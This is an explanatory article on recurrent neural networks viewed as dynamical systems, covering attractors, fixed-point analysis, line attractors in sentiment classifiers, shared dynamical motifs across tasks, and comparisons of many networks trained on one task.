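# What attractors and state trajectories show about how recurrent neural networks learn

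## Recurrent networks as dynamical systems

A recurrent neural network is an artificial neural network that reads a sequence one element at a time and feeds its own internal activity back into itself at every step. Engineers have used such networks for speech recognition and translation, where the right response to the present input depends on earlier ones, and neuroscientists use them as simplified models of circuits in the brain. The feedback also makes a recurrent network a dynamical system in the mathematical sense: it has a state, and a rule that turns the present state into the next one. The rule has the form

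h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t))

where x(t) is the input at step t and h(t) is the *state*, the vector of all hidden-unit activities at that moment. (Hidden units are the ones inside the network, as opposed to its inputs and outputs.) The function F contains the weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. In the standard version each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs, both from outside and from the other hidden units, and passes the sum through a squashing function such as tanh, which keeps the result between −1 and 1. A separate readout turns the state into an output.

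Al Mubasher and Awad (2026), in *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, define a state as information that, together with the present input, is enough to work out what happens next without the rest of the history. So anything a recurrent network retains from earlier in a sequence must be in its hidden state h.

### Why the weights alone explain little

A recurrent network's behaviour is hard to read directly from its weights, even when all of them are available, partly because the hidden units have no natural order. Reordering the units, and the rows and columns of the weight matrix to match, does not change the function the network computes. A network of 100 hidden units has about 10^158 such reorderings. With tanh units, flipping the sign of a unit together with all the weights into and out of it also leaves the output unchanged. *Fractal basin geometry and the limits to predictability and reproducibility*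 (2025) calls parameter changes that preserve the function "symmetries" and describes them as abundant in deep networks. Because of them, two networks can compute the same function even though their weight matrices differ in nearly every entry.

A clever enough sorting procedure might remove that obstacle, but repetition is a deeper problem. A weight describes a single step, while the network's behaviour comes from hundreds of steps in a row. Suppose a unit with no squashing function multiplies its activity by 0.99 at each step. After 500 steps, less than 1 per cent of the activity remains. If the factor is 1.01 instead, the activity grows 145-fold. The two weights are almost the same, and their size doesn't show that activity fades in one case and grows rapidly in the other. To see that, one has to follow the *trajectory*, the path the state takes as the network processes a sequence with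 its weights fixed.

### One unit, worked through

The smallest recurrent network has a single hidden unit with a single weight w from the unit back to itself. Without input, its rule is

h(t+1) = tanh(w h(t)).

With w = 0.5 and a starting state of 0.8, the unit's next four states are 0.38, 0.19, 0.09 and 0.05. Every other starting state also decays toward 0, so the unit soon loses its initial value. The state 0 is a *fixed point*, a state that the update rule maps to itself under a given input (here, none). It is also an *attractor*, a state or set of states to which nearby trajectories converge. An attractor's *basin of attraction* is the set of starting states from which the network ends up at that attractor. At w = 0.5, the basin of 0 contains every possible starting state.

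When w = 1.5 and the unit starts at 0.1, its state climbs through 0.15, 0.22, 0.32 and 0.44 and settles near +0.86. If it starts at −0.1, it settles near −0.86. The state 0 still maps to itself, but it is now an unstable fixed point because any small push moves the unit away from it. It separates two basins, one of positive states and one of negative states.

The slope of the update rule at a fixed point determines whether the point is stable or unstable. For this unit the slope is w(1 − h²). At h = 0 the slope is w, so a small displacement halves at each step when w = 0.5 and grows by half when w = 1.5. At h = ±0.86 with w = 1.5, the slope is about 0.39, so a small displacement shrinks by more than 99 per cent in five steps. In a network with many units, the slope is replaced by the *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the next state with respect to the current state. Its eigenvalues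 are the factors by which displacements grow or shrink along particular directions. If all of them are below 1 in absolute value, the fixed point is stable.

As w increases from 0.5 to 1.5, the unit goes from one stable state to two. The change happens at w = 1, where the slope at 0 passes 1. This is a *bifurcation*, a qualitative change in the fixed points or cycles, or in their stability, as a weight varies. Vecoven, Ernst and Drion (2020), in *A bio-inspired bistable recurrent cell allows for long-lasting memory*, prove the corresponding result for a slightly richer unit. Without input, their cell keeps a fraction c of its old state and takes the rest from tanh(a h). Its fixed points satisfy h = tanh(a h) whatever c is, so they are the same as the simple unit's, with one stable state for a up to 1 and two for any larger a.

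The unit's two stable states let it store one bit. With an input x(t), its update becomes h(t+1) = tanh(1.5 h(t) + x(t)). If the unit is resting at −0.86, a single pulse of +2 raises it to 0.61, inside the other basin, and after the pulse it climbs to +0.86 and stays there. A pulse of +1 raises it only to −0.28, and it falls back to −0.86. The stored bit therefore changes only when the input is strong enough. *Beyond exploding and vanishing gradients* (Ribeiro, Tiels and colleagues, 2020) defines long-term memory in general along these lines. The network remembers because a state that has entered an attractor stays in it, and the memory is robust because a state disturbed within the basin returns to the attractor.

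Storing a bit in a bistable cell is useful in practice, at least on tasks designed to need it. Vecoven and colleagues gave networks 600 random numbers and asked for the first one back. Guessing gives a mean squared error of 1. After 30,000 training updates, the two standard designs for long sequences, the LSTM and the GRU, still had errors of about 1. Networks of bistable cells had an error of 0.16, and a variant in which the cells also influence one another had an error of 0.0005. These are averages over three runs on a toy problem. Bistability helped only when the memory had to last, and with only 50 numbers to read, the GRU did slightly better than both bistable networks.

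### Cycles, saddles and slow points

Even a single unit can produce a cycle. With w = −1.5, its state keeps alternating between +0.86 and −0.86. This pair of states is also an attractor, though neither state is a fixed point. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) explains how to test the stability of a cycle of any length by multiplying the Jacobians around the loop. Here the product is (−0.39) × (−0.39), or about 0.15, so the cycle is stable. The average activity of a whole network can behave similarly. In *Microscopic instability in recurrent neural networks* (2015), it splits into two stable levels when the mean connection is positive and strong enough, and oscillates when the mean connection is strongly negative.

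A *saddle* attracts along some directions and repels along others, so it needs at least two units. A network made of the w = 0.5 unit and the w = 1.5 unit, with no connections between them, has a saddle at (0, 0). It attracts trajectories along the first unit's axis and repels them along the second's. A trajectory that starts at (0.8, 0.01) moves towards the saddle, slows down near it, and then moves away towards (0, 0.86).

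A *line attractor* is an attractor made of a continuous line of nearly fixed points. A network can use its position along the line to store a graded quantity, such as the running balance of praise and complaint in a restaurant review. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) reports line attractors in networks trained to classify reviews.

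A *slow point* is a state where the speed of change has a local minimum that is small but not zero. The one-unit network has one if w = 1.5 and the input stays at 0.22. That input is just strong enough to eliminate the lower stable state, so a unit that starts at −0.86 must eventually go up. But near −0.58 it moves by less than 0.01 per step, and it needs 32 steps to cross zero. Anyone who watched it for only ten steps could easily mistake the slow point for a fixed point. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) advises expecting approximate fixed points in trained networks rather than exact ones, and researchers search for both numerically.

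The last example also shows that fixed points depend on the input as well as the network. When the input changes at every step, the fixed points move, and the state may never reach any of them, but they can still shape its path. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) examines a Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates an internal state over a series of ticks, with a memory that shifts the fixed point each time. Across 128 images, the state followed the moving fixed point one tick late, with a mean distance of 5.9 from the previous tick's fixed point and 41.4 from the current one.

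### Two clocks

In the examples so far, w was chosen to suit each example. In practice, training sets w, usually by gradient descent through unrolled time. The computer treats the steps of a sequence as the layers of one deep network, all with the same weights, runs it forward and measures the error at the output. It then works backwards through the layers to find how a small change in each weight would alter the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error. The backward pass multiplies Jacobians together, which can make gradients vanish or explode.

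This gives a recurrent network two separate clocks. *Processing time* counts the steps within one input sequence. On this clock the state moves and the weights stand still. *Training time* counts the updates to the weights. Suppose the task is to remember for 20 steps whether the unit started at +0.8 or −0.8, and suppose training raises w from 0.5 to 1.5. Four checkpoints, copies of the weight saved along the way, would look like this:

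| w at the checkpoint | Stable states | Slope there | State 20 steps after starting at +0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | below 0.000001 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 1.2 | −0.66 and +0.66 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| 1.5 | −0.86 and +0.86 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

Each row summarises a run in processing time, and lower rows come later in training. The unit gains a one-bit memory once training raises w above 1.

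The table also shows that a network can succeed on short sequences without having an attractor for each thing it remembers. At w = 1.0 the unit's only attractor is 0, but its state decays so slowly that it passes the test: after 20 steps, it is at 0.26 from a start of 0.8, and would be at −0.26 from a start of −0.8. Newly formed attractors are also of little use at first. At w = 1.01 the two stable states are at only ±0.17, and a small disturbance shrinks by just 2 per cent per step.

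Activity and learning can be treated as separate dynamical systems in other networks too. Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, describes training as a second dynamical system whose state is the weights, and notes that a language model's weights stay fixed while it generates text. The separation can be looser. Vaidya (2026), in *Learning-Induced Dynamical Transition in Recurrent Neural Networks*, analyses a random network whose output feeds back into it and whose readout weights change while the activity is still running, but slowly enough that the activity has time to adjust to each new setting. The network starts out chaotic, with irregular activity that never settles, and learning strengthens the feedback until the chaos stops. For a given connection strength, this happens at a definite level of output, and the learning rate affects only how long the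 network takes to reach it.

A recurrent network's state changes as it runs, and its weights change during training. What a finished network does and how it came to do it are therefore separate questions, though it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to both. The unit at w = 1.5 has two attractors, each with its own basin, so it can store one bit. That fully answers the first question, but it doesn't show how the unit came to have this memory. Training might have moved w from 0.5 to 1.5, crossing the bifurcation on the way, or someone might have set w to 1.5 at the start, in which case training contributed nothing to the memory.

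The Continuous Thought Machine's architecture produces attracting fixed points even without training. In the trained model, the largest eigenvalue at every fixed point was below 1 in absolute value, with a median of 0.15, so all the fixed points attract. An untrained model also had attracting fixed points (median 0.05), as did a model with trained image processing and an untrained recurrent part (median 0.24).

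Other networks start out more like the unit at w = 0.5. *Warming up recurrent neural networks to maximise reachable multistability greatly improves learning* (Lambrechts, De Geeter and colleagues, 2021) reports that most classical recurrent networks have a single stable equilibrium before training. In *On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023), every network began with one stable fixed point for each input symbol and bifurcated later. In networks like these, extra attractors after training are decent evidence that learning created them. One still has to check the starting point, and even a before-and-after comparison doesn't show when the attractors appeared or whether performance improved at the same time.

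### Where the view came from

Attractors were first used in recurrent networks to store chosen memories. In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield described a network whose attractors were the stored patterns, so that when it started from a damaged pattern it would return to the intact one. The weights were set by a simple rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together, and Al Mubasher and Awad put the capacity at about 0.14 patterns per unit. The idea appealed to neuroscientists, who had long recorded cells that keep firing after a stimulus has gone, much as the unit at w = 1.5 holds its value after the pulse. *Synthesis of recurrent neural networks for dynamical system simulation* (2015) cites the importance of attractors in neuroscience as a reason to build networks with chosen attractors. Meanwhile, physicists worked out how large networks with random, untrained weights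 behave.

Recurrent networks that learn from examples date from the 1980s, according to *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (Pascanu, Mikolov and Bengio, 2012). In the first half of the 1990s, Kenji Doya was already studying how a single unit can cross a bifurcation during training, and Eisenmann and colleagues believe he was the first to point this out. Dissecting larger trained networks became a programme of its own some twenty years later, with Sussillo and Barak's *Opening the Black Box* (2012). They trained networks on three tasks and, according to the abstract, could infer the mechanism in every case from the fixed points, the slow points and the dynamics near them. To explain the motive for this work, *Reverse engineering trained networks*, a Technion page about Barak's research, compares knowing the training rule but not the trained network to knowing the laws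 of evolution but not the biology of a particular organism.

A trained network's dynamics alone don't reveal how it learned, just as an organism's anatomy alone doesn't reveal its evolutionary history. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish their work from Sussillo and Barak's on this point. They froze each network after every pass through the training data, gave it a constant input, ran it for hundreds of steps until it settled, and plotted where it ended up. In a network learning to produce sine waves, the plots showed a cycle replacing a stable fixed point partway through training. Such changes are also hard to analyze theoretically. *High-dimensional dynamical systems* (2025), which builds on forty years of work on random recurrent networks, leaves the stability of attractors over training time for future work and calls the analysis "very challenging". Part of the difficulty is the amount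 of work, since researchers must analyze each checkpoint as a separate network with frozen weights before comparing it with the next.

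## Fixed points and attractors in finished networks

To analyze a network with frozen weights, a researcher first has to find its fixed points. One way is to hold the input constant and run the network until it settles, which finds attractors. Running the update rule backwards finds points that repel in every direction. Neither method finds saddles, because trajectories leave a saddle along some direction whether time runs forwards or backwards. This is a serious limitation because the borders between basins of attraction pass through saddles.

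Sussillo and Barak got round the problem by minimising a function instead of running the network. In discrete time the function is

q(h) = ½ |F(h, x) − h|²

which is half the squared distance that the state moves in one step under a constant input x. Every fixed point has q = 0, stable or not, and q is positive everywhere else. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on its task, record the states it visits, and pick several hundred of them as starting points.
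2. Hold the input constant, often at zero. From each starting point, adjust h (not the weights) so that q gets smaller.
3. Keep the states where the minimisation ends. If q is zero to within numerical precision, the state is a fixed point. If q has stopped at a small positive minimum, it is a slow point.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each of these states and treat the network nearby as linear.
5. Read stability and memory from the Jacobian's eigenvalues.

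In the one-unit network with w = 1.5, minimising q can lead to a different point than running the network does. If the unit starts at 0.1 and runs, it rises to 0.86. A search that starts at 0.1 moves to the unstable fixed point at 0, because q falls in that direction. Any starting point between −0.44 and +0.44 leads the search to 0, and any other leads it to one of the two attractors. With a constant input of 0.22, q also has a minimum of about 0.00003 at the slow point, where the lower stable state and the unstable one merged and vanished. Researchers call such a remnant a *ghost*. A search would report it with a q cutoff of 10⁻⁴ but not with one of 10⁻⁸, and researchers have used both.

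### From eigenvalues to memory

Near a fixed point, a small displacement along an eigenvector of the Jacobian with eigenvalue λ shrinks to λ^t of its size after t steps. Setting λ^t equal to e^(−t/τ) gives the time constant

τ = −1/ln(λ)

for λ between 0 and 1. After τ steps, about 37 per cent of the displacement remains.

| Eigenvalue λ | Time constant τ, in steps | Share left after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
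| 0.5 | 1.4 | practically nothing |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 0.5% |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 61% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 95% |

Raising an eigenvalue from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the memory about ten times as long. Memory in a trained network therefore depends mostly on the eigenvalues very close to 1.

A linear approximation around a point is accurate where the Jacobian's contribution outweighs both the curvature of the update rule and the network's remaining movement at that point. This movement is zero at a fixed point and very small at a slow point, so Sussillo and Barak linearise around both.

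### Three bits and 26 fixed points

One test case is a three-bit memory, or flip-flop. The network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for occasional pulses of +1 or −1. Each output must show the sign of the last pulse on its own input, regardless of the other two. Between pulses, the network must hold one of 2³ = 8 memories.

One can easily build such a device by hand from three separate units with w = 1.5. Each unit has fixed points at −0.86, 0 and +0.86, so the three have 27 together. Eight are stable and sit at the corners of a cube. A saddle with one unstable direction sits at the middle of each of the 12 edges. The fixed points at the centres of the six faces have two unstable directions each, and the one at the centre of the cube has three.

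Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units on examples, then searched for fixed points starting from 600 states that the network had passed through while switching between memories. They found 26 distinct fixed points.

| Unstable directions | Three separate units | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (attractors) | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 |
| 2 | 6 | none found |
| 3 | 1 | none found |
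| 4 | 0 | 2 |

The total numbers of fixed points are close only by coincidence. Both devices have eight attractors, one for each memory, with saddles between them. The trained network is less regular, since some pairs of its attractors have more than one saddle between them, and the two points with four unstable directions connect groups of three memories for no obvious purpose. The search might also have missed fixed points among states that the network never visits.

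Sussillo and Barak tested whether a saddle between two memories affects how the network switches between them. They repeated the switch from (−1, −1, −1) to (+1, −1, −1) with pulses of sizes from 0 to 1, although the task has only full-sized pulses. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the saddle, until at a certain size it crossed over to the new memory. The one-unit network has the same kind of threshold, between pulses of +1 and +2. The trained network's state has 1,000 coordinates, but the memory it settles into depends only on which side of the saddle's border the state is on after the pulse.

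### Oscillations and graded values

Fixed points can also explain behaviour that stays well away from them. In a second test, a network of 200 units had to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, specified by a constant input. For each input, Sussillo and Barak found a fixed point in the middle of the loop that the state travels around. Each point had exactly two unstable directions, along which the state spirals outwards. The speed of the spiral, given by the eigenvalues of the linear approximation, closely matched the target frequency in all 51 cases.

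Their third network, with 100 units, had to output the average of the last two input pulses. The pulses could take any value, so the network had to store two graded numbers. The ideal solution is a plane of attracting fixed points, with one direction for each number. Training produced an approximation of this plane, a two-dimensional sheet of slow points with only two true fixed points. The state drifts noticeably along the sheet over 1,000 seconds of simulated time, but a trial lasts about 30 seconds, so the drift hardly affects the answer.

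Sussillo and Barak then damaged this network by adding random noise to recurrent weights throughout it. The output drifted more, although the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average. The search found the sheet in roughly the same place, but the state now moved faster at every point on it, which explained the extra drift.

### Counting praise and complaint

All three tasks were deliberately simple and left open whether the method would reveal anything in a network that processes real text. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* tests this on networks that classify reviews as positive or negative. The study covers four architectures (the standard recurrent network, the LSTM, the GRU, and the Update Gate RNN, a simpler gated design) and three datasets (50,000 film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855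 sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank).

When a trained LSTM reads Yelp reviews, two or three directions in its state space capture about 90 per cent of the variation in its activity, even though the activity looks like noise when plotted unit by unit. The activity of an untrained LSTM reading the same reviews spreads over many more directions. A search found about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture, and in the LSTM they lay along a curve that runs in the same direction as the readout. Words such as "amazing" push the state towards one end of the curve, words such as "horrible" push it towards the other, and neutral words barely move it.

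The eigenvalues determine how long a push to the network's state lasts. Along the curve, the time constant is around 1,000 words (an eigenvalue of about 0.999). The next two directions have time constants of around 100 words, and the rest have shorter ones. An average Yelp review has about 175 words. Over that length, a push with a time constant of 100 words shrinks to 17 per cent of its original size, while a push along the curve keeps 84 per cent, so a complaint at the start of a review counts almost as much as one at the end.

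A word usually pushes the state in many directions at once, and only part of the push ends up on the curve. Two vectors belonging to the slowest eigenvalue λ determine which part. If u is the immediate push from a word, its effect k steps later is approximately

λ^k (ℓ · u) r

where r is the right eigenvector, the direction in which the network keeps the memory, and ℓ is the left eigenvector, which measures how much of the push gets into that memory. If the network is adding up evidence along a line, r should point along the curve, and ℓ · u should have opposite signs for positive and negative words and be near zero for neutral ones. The study confirmed both predictions. It took its lists of positive and negative words from a separate classifier, so the test was not circular.

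The linear approximation predicted the LSTM's next state with an error of about 10 per cent. These errors accumulated over a whole review, so the linearised network classified much worse than the original. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3 per cent of the LSTM's performance, so the simple idea of adding up evidence doesn't explain the linearised network's poor results.

If the networks mostly count good and bad words, they shouldn't do much better than a "bag-of-words" classifier, which ignores word order. On IMDB that classifier scored 88.5 per cent, and all four networks scored slightly lower, between 86.9 and 88.0. On Yelp it scored 93.4 per cent, and the three gated networks scored between 95.1 and 95.8. These networks have therefore learned something that the line attractor doesn't account for, which adds about two percentage points. The study suggests that they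 may recognise phrases such as "not bad". The standard network trained on Yelp was an exception among the architectures because it had an unstable oscillation.

### Selecting one input and ignoring another

Neuroscientists call the same left eigenvector the *selection vector* and use it to help explain how a circuit can add up evidence from one source while ignoring simultaneous evidence from another.

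Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013), in *Context-dependent computation by recurrent dynamics in prefrontal cortex*, showed two macaques a display of moving coloured dots. Depending on a cue, the monkeys had to report either the main direction of motion or the main colour. In 388 recordings of single units and 1,014 of small groups, signals about the irrelevant feature reached the prefrontal cortex but hardly affected the choice. The recordings showed no evidence that the brain filtered out these signals earlier, as many researchers had expected it to. A recurrent network trained on the same task behaved similarly, and its mechanism combined an approximate line attractor, where the network accumulates its choice, with a selection vector.

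A network with three coordinates can illustrate this. The first coordinate is the position along the choice line, and the other two register motion and colour. Suppose that in the motion context each step moves half of the motion coordinate onto the choice line and halves the colour coordinate. A motion pulse then takes the state from (0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 0), to (0.75, 0.25, 0) and eventually to (1, 0, 0). A colour pulse of the same size goes from (0, 0, 1) to (0, 0, 0.5) to (0, 0, 0.25) and disappears. The selection vector in this context is (1, 1, 0), and its dot product with each pulse gives the pulse's final effect on the choice coordinate, 1 for motion and 0 for colour. In the colour context the roles are reversed and the selection vector is (1, 0, 1). Both pulses enter the network in either context, but the cue, a constant input, changes the Jacobian and therefore what happens to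 each pulse afterwards.

*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* gives the general rule that a pulse i moves the choice by s · i, where s is the selection vector. The product can change between contexts because s changes, as in the example, or because the input i does, which weakens the argument from the network to the brain. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted linear models to recordings from monkeys and found that a model whose recurrent dynamics change between contexts works as well as one whose inputs change subtly. According to *Elucidating the selection mechanisms in context-dependent computation through low-rank neural network modeling*, classical analysis of neural dynamics can't tell the main candidate mechanisms apart. The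 trained network of Mante and colleagues therefore shows that selection without a filter is possible, but not that monkeys select this way.

### Shared parts and what happens without them

A network can reuse what it learns on one task for another only if it is trained on more than one. In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) trained each network on 15 tasks, with an extra input indicating the current task. In the MemoryPro task, the network receives a direction on a circle, holds it through a delay and then responds in that direction. In MemoryAnti, it responds in the opposite direction.

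Apart from noise, the inputs in these tasks stay constant within each phase of a trial and change abruptly between phases. Each phase therefore has its own set of fixed points, which is why *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* considers these networks well suited to fixed-point analysis. In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the fixed points during the delay form a ring, in effect a line attractor closed into a circle, and the position on the ring stores the direction. The readout can't detect this position until the signal to respond arrives and the ring rotates in state space.

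Driscoll and colleagues tested whether the ring in the delay and the ring in the response are one object by changing one phase's input into the other's in steps of 5 per cent and searching for fixed points at every step. They found a ring at every step. They then used the same technique to compare tasks. In the 15-task networks, tasks that require memory of a direction share a ring, and two tasks that require memory of only a category share a pair of point attractors. Driscoll and colleagues call these reusable pieces *dynamical motifs*. Not every pair of tasks shares them. When they interpolated between the stimulus-phase inputs of DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response in the opposite direction, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response in the same direction, the relevant fixed point jumped to a different place. A jump is weaker evidence than a smooth connection, because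 another route between the two inputs might have avoided it.

The motifs also predict what happens when part of the network stops working. Driscoll and colleagues grouped the units of a 128-unit network by the task phases in which their activity varied most, then silenced one group at a time. Silencing the group most active in delayed responses impaired only tasks with a delayed response. In MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, the fixed points and trajectories hardly changed during the stimulus phase, but in the response phase the ring no longer rotated towards the readout, so the network couldn't turn its memory into an answer. Silencing a different group disrupted MemoryAnti but hardly changed the fixed points of MemoryPro.

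The lesion results are stronger evidence than a resemblance between plots, but the match between groups of units and motifs is loose. The boundaries between groups depend on an arbitrary threshold, and Driscoll and colleagues had to silence two neighbouring groups together for two of the six lesions presented. The match also depends on the type of unit. In networks whose units can only have positive activity, motifs correspond to particular units. Networks of tanh units contain similar motifs, but spread across the units, so there is no obvious group to silence.

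Driscoll and colleagues also trained networks on every task except MemoryAnti, froze their weights, and then trained only the weights from a new input that signals MemoryAnti. The networks learned the task quickly. Networks first trained on only DelayAnti and MemoryPro learned it about as fast and as well, because together those two tasks supply the two motifs that MemoryAnti needs. Networks whose earlier tasks didn't include an opposite response learned slowly and unevenly. Tasks that rely on a motif no other task uses were mostly harder to add this way, as one would expect if a frozen network can only recombine motifs it already has.

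### Fewer attractors than answers

In the flip-flop, every answer has its own attractor, but not every network that sorts things into classes has one for each class. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo (2026) found this in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem*, when they trained small recurrent networks on SNIPS, a dataset of 14,484 requests to a voice assistant, such as asking for the weather or a song. Each request belongs to one of seven types, or intents.

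As a network reads a request, its state moves outwards from the origin and ends in one of seven well-separated clusters, one for each intent. The readout has one vector per intent, and each vector points almost exactly at the matching cluster. The average cosine similarity was between 0.93 and 0.96, where 1 would be perfect alignment. But searches from more than 25,000 starting states found fewer than seven attractors:

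| Network | Hidden units | Attractors | Saddles with one unstable direction | Saddles with more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 10 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Standard | 16 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The demands of each task help explain this result. A flip-flop has to hold its answer until the next pulse, however long that takes. An intent classifier gives its answer at the last word, so its state only has to be in the right region at that moment. For every network in the table, the number of attractors differs from the number of classes.

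The study also used trajectories to diagnose errors in a GRU trained on ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which about 74 per cent of the sentences have the same intent. The network's overall accuracy was 93.7 per cent, but its performance varied widely between intents. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.97 for "flight" and 0 for "meal", an intent with six training examples. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues distinguish two possible causes of errors. The final states for an intent may not form a distinct cluster, or the readout vector may not point at the cluster. Sentences about meals have both problems. Sentences about flight numbers form a reasonable cluster, but the readout vector points elsewhere (cosine similarity 0.57), and the F1 score is only 0.40.

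That diagnosis suggests repairing the network by adjusting the readout and leaving the recurrent weights unchanged, but the study doesn't report trying this. The diagnosis is at best a promising hypothesis, because it rests on only eight test sentences about flight numbers.

### The case for this level of description

The strongest argument for describing a network by its fixed points is that the description omits most of the network's details but can still predict its behavior. The flip-flop network has a million recurrent connections, but eight attractors and the saddles between them are enough to explain which memories it can hold and why a weak pulse fails to change one. In the sentiment networks, one number per word, ℓ · u, gives most of that word's lasting effect.

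The interventions make it unlikely that a short description merely summarises behaviour the researcher has already seen. The saddle explains the effects of intermediate pulses, which were not part of the flip-flop task. When a group of units was silenced in the multitask networks, which had never run that way, the pattern of damage matched the motifs. A list of the weights would not have shown which tasks would suffer or which new task the network could learn from a single added input. The evidence is strongest for small networks on tasks with clear phases. It is weaker for the text classifiers, where it rests mainly on how well the linear approximation fits.

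### What a finished network leaves out

None of this reveals the order in which the parts formed. Suppose the three weights in the hand-built flip-flop start at 0.5 and rise to 1.5 one after another. Each unit gains its second stable state when its weight passes 1, so the number of attractors goes from one to two, then four, then eight. If the three weights rise together, the number jumps from one to eight. Both histories end with identical weights, and therefore the same fixed points, eigenvalues and responses to every pulse, so examining the finished network cannot distinguish them.

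Sussillo and Barak trained their flip-flop network with a method that changes only the output weights, which affect the dynamics because the outputs feed back into the network. For the other two tasks, they used a method that changes all the weights. They consider it a strength of their technique that it helped them understand the results of both training methods. The technique applies to both because it takes the weights as given, regardless of how they were learned.

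Finished networks also don't show why training reached one solution and not another, particularly since networks trained the same way can differ internally. Driscoll and colleagues first suspected that their networks shared motifs across tasks because they had too few units. But networks nearly ten times as large, trained without noise, shared motifs too, which rules out a simple shortage of units as the cause. Driscoll and colleagues think the networks share motifs because the tasks are made of common subtasks, and add that the way gradient descent learns could also play a part. Both explanations predict the same shared ring at the end of training.

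## Comparing many networks trained on the same task

Sussillo and Barak's flip-flop network has eight attractors, and its task has eight memories. Studying one network isn't enough to tell whether the task determines the attractors, so that any network trained on it would end up with the same eight. Several groups have therefore trained hundreds or thousands of networks on a single task, varying the design, the starting weights or the training method, and compared the results. Some found nearly the same fixed points every time, while others found several quite different mechanisms.

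### Weights, geometry and topology

Whether two networks count as the same depends on which properties are compared. Weights are the least useful property to compare, because they depend on the arbitrary order of the units.

To compare the *geometry* of two networks, researchers give both the same inputs, record their states, and look for a linear map from one set of states onto the other. The order of the units does not affect this comparison. To compare *topology*, researchers also disregard the shape of each set of states and consider only which fixed points exist, how many unstable directions each one has, and which points lead to which.

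Suppose two networks each store two bits. One has its four attractors at the corners of a square, the other at the corners of a trapezium. Linear maps keep parallel lines parallel, so no linear map can turn the square into the trapezium, and the two networks differ in geometry. But if both networks have one saddle between each pair of neighbouring attractors, they have the same topology, and the same explanation covers how a pulse switches either network from one attractor to another.

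In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) compared geometry and topology in networks trained on each of three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, the sine-wave task, and a version of the context task in which the network must output the running total of one noisy input while ignoring another. For each task, they trained networks with every combination of four architectures (the same four as in the sentiment study), two activation functions, three network sizes and four strengths of penalty on large weights. They trained each of these 96 designs with 30 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task.

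Topology in the flip-flop task was measured by starting each network 100 times from just beside each fixed point and recording where it ended up. This gives a table of transition probabilities for each network, and two networks are considered similar in topology if their tables are similar.

The networks' geometry clustered by architecture and activation function, but the topology of the flip-flop networks hardly clustered at all. In the sine-wave task, the fixed points followed the pattern that Sussillo and Barak found. In the context task, every architecture produced an approximate line attractor, although the standard network added up its input along a single direction and the gated networks spread the sum over many directions. The topology in the context task still varied somewhat with the activation function.

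The geometry of a network's activity can be a poor guide to what the network has learned. In one comparison, Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that activity in a trained tanh network correlated better with activity in untrained networks than with activity in a trained network using ReLU, an activation function that sets negative values to zero.

The result on topology has a weakness, though, because the method can compare only networks with equal numbers of fixed points. The study therefore discarded flip-flop networks that didn't have the usual number, which made up less than 10 per cent of the population but were the most likely to have a different topology. The saddles may also be less consistent across networks than the attractors. The network that the study presents as representative has saddles with one, two and three unstable directions, like the hand-built device made of three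 separate units, whereas Sussillo and Barak's network had saddles with one and four.

### Other learning rules, and noisier inputs

All of those networks learned by gradient descent, which may be quite unlike the way brains learn. McMahan, Kleinman and Kao (2021), in *Learning rule influences recurrent network representations but not attractor structure*, trained 1,920 networks of 50 units with four different rules:

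- Backpropagation through time, the usual form of gradient descent.
- A genetic algorithm, which keeps the best five networks of each generation and fills the next with slightly altered copies of them.
- A Hebbian rule, which changes connections between units that fluctuated together, depending on how the error on that trial compared with the recent average.
- Full-FORCE, which fits the network's activity to that of a second, random network that receives the correct output as an input.

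In the simplest task, a network received one noisy input for 750 milliseconds and then had to report whether the input's mean was positive or negative. Harder versions had two to six inputs and a cue indicating which one to judge.

At the standard noise level, attractors did not distinguish networks trained with different learning rules. McMahan and colleagues measured this with the silhouette score, which is near 1 if networks trained with the same rule form tight, separate clusters and near 0 if the groups overlap. For attractor topology, the score was −0.02 with one input and 0.003 with two. The geometry came to depend on the rule as they added inputs. Between backpropagation and the genetic algorithm, the geometry score rose from 0.10 with two inputs to 0.44 with six, while the topology score stayed close to zero. The Hebbian rule and full-FORCE didn't reach 90 per cent accuracy with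 more than two inputs, so the finding for harder tasks is based on only two rules.

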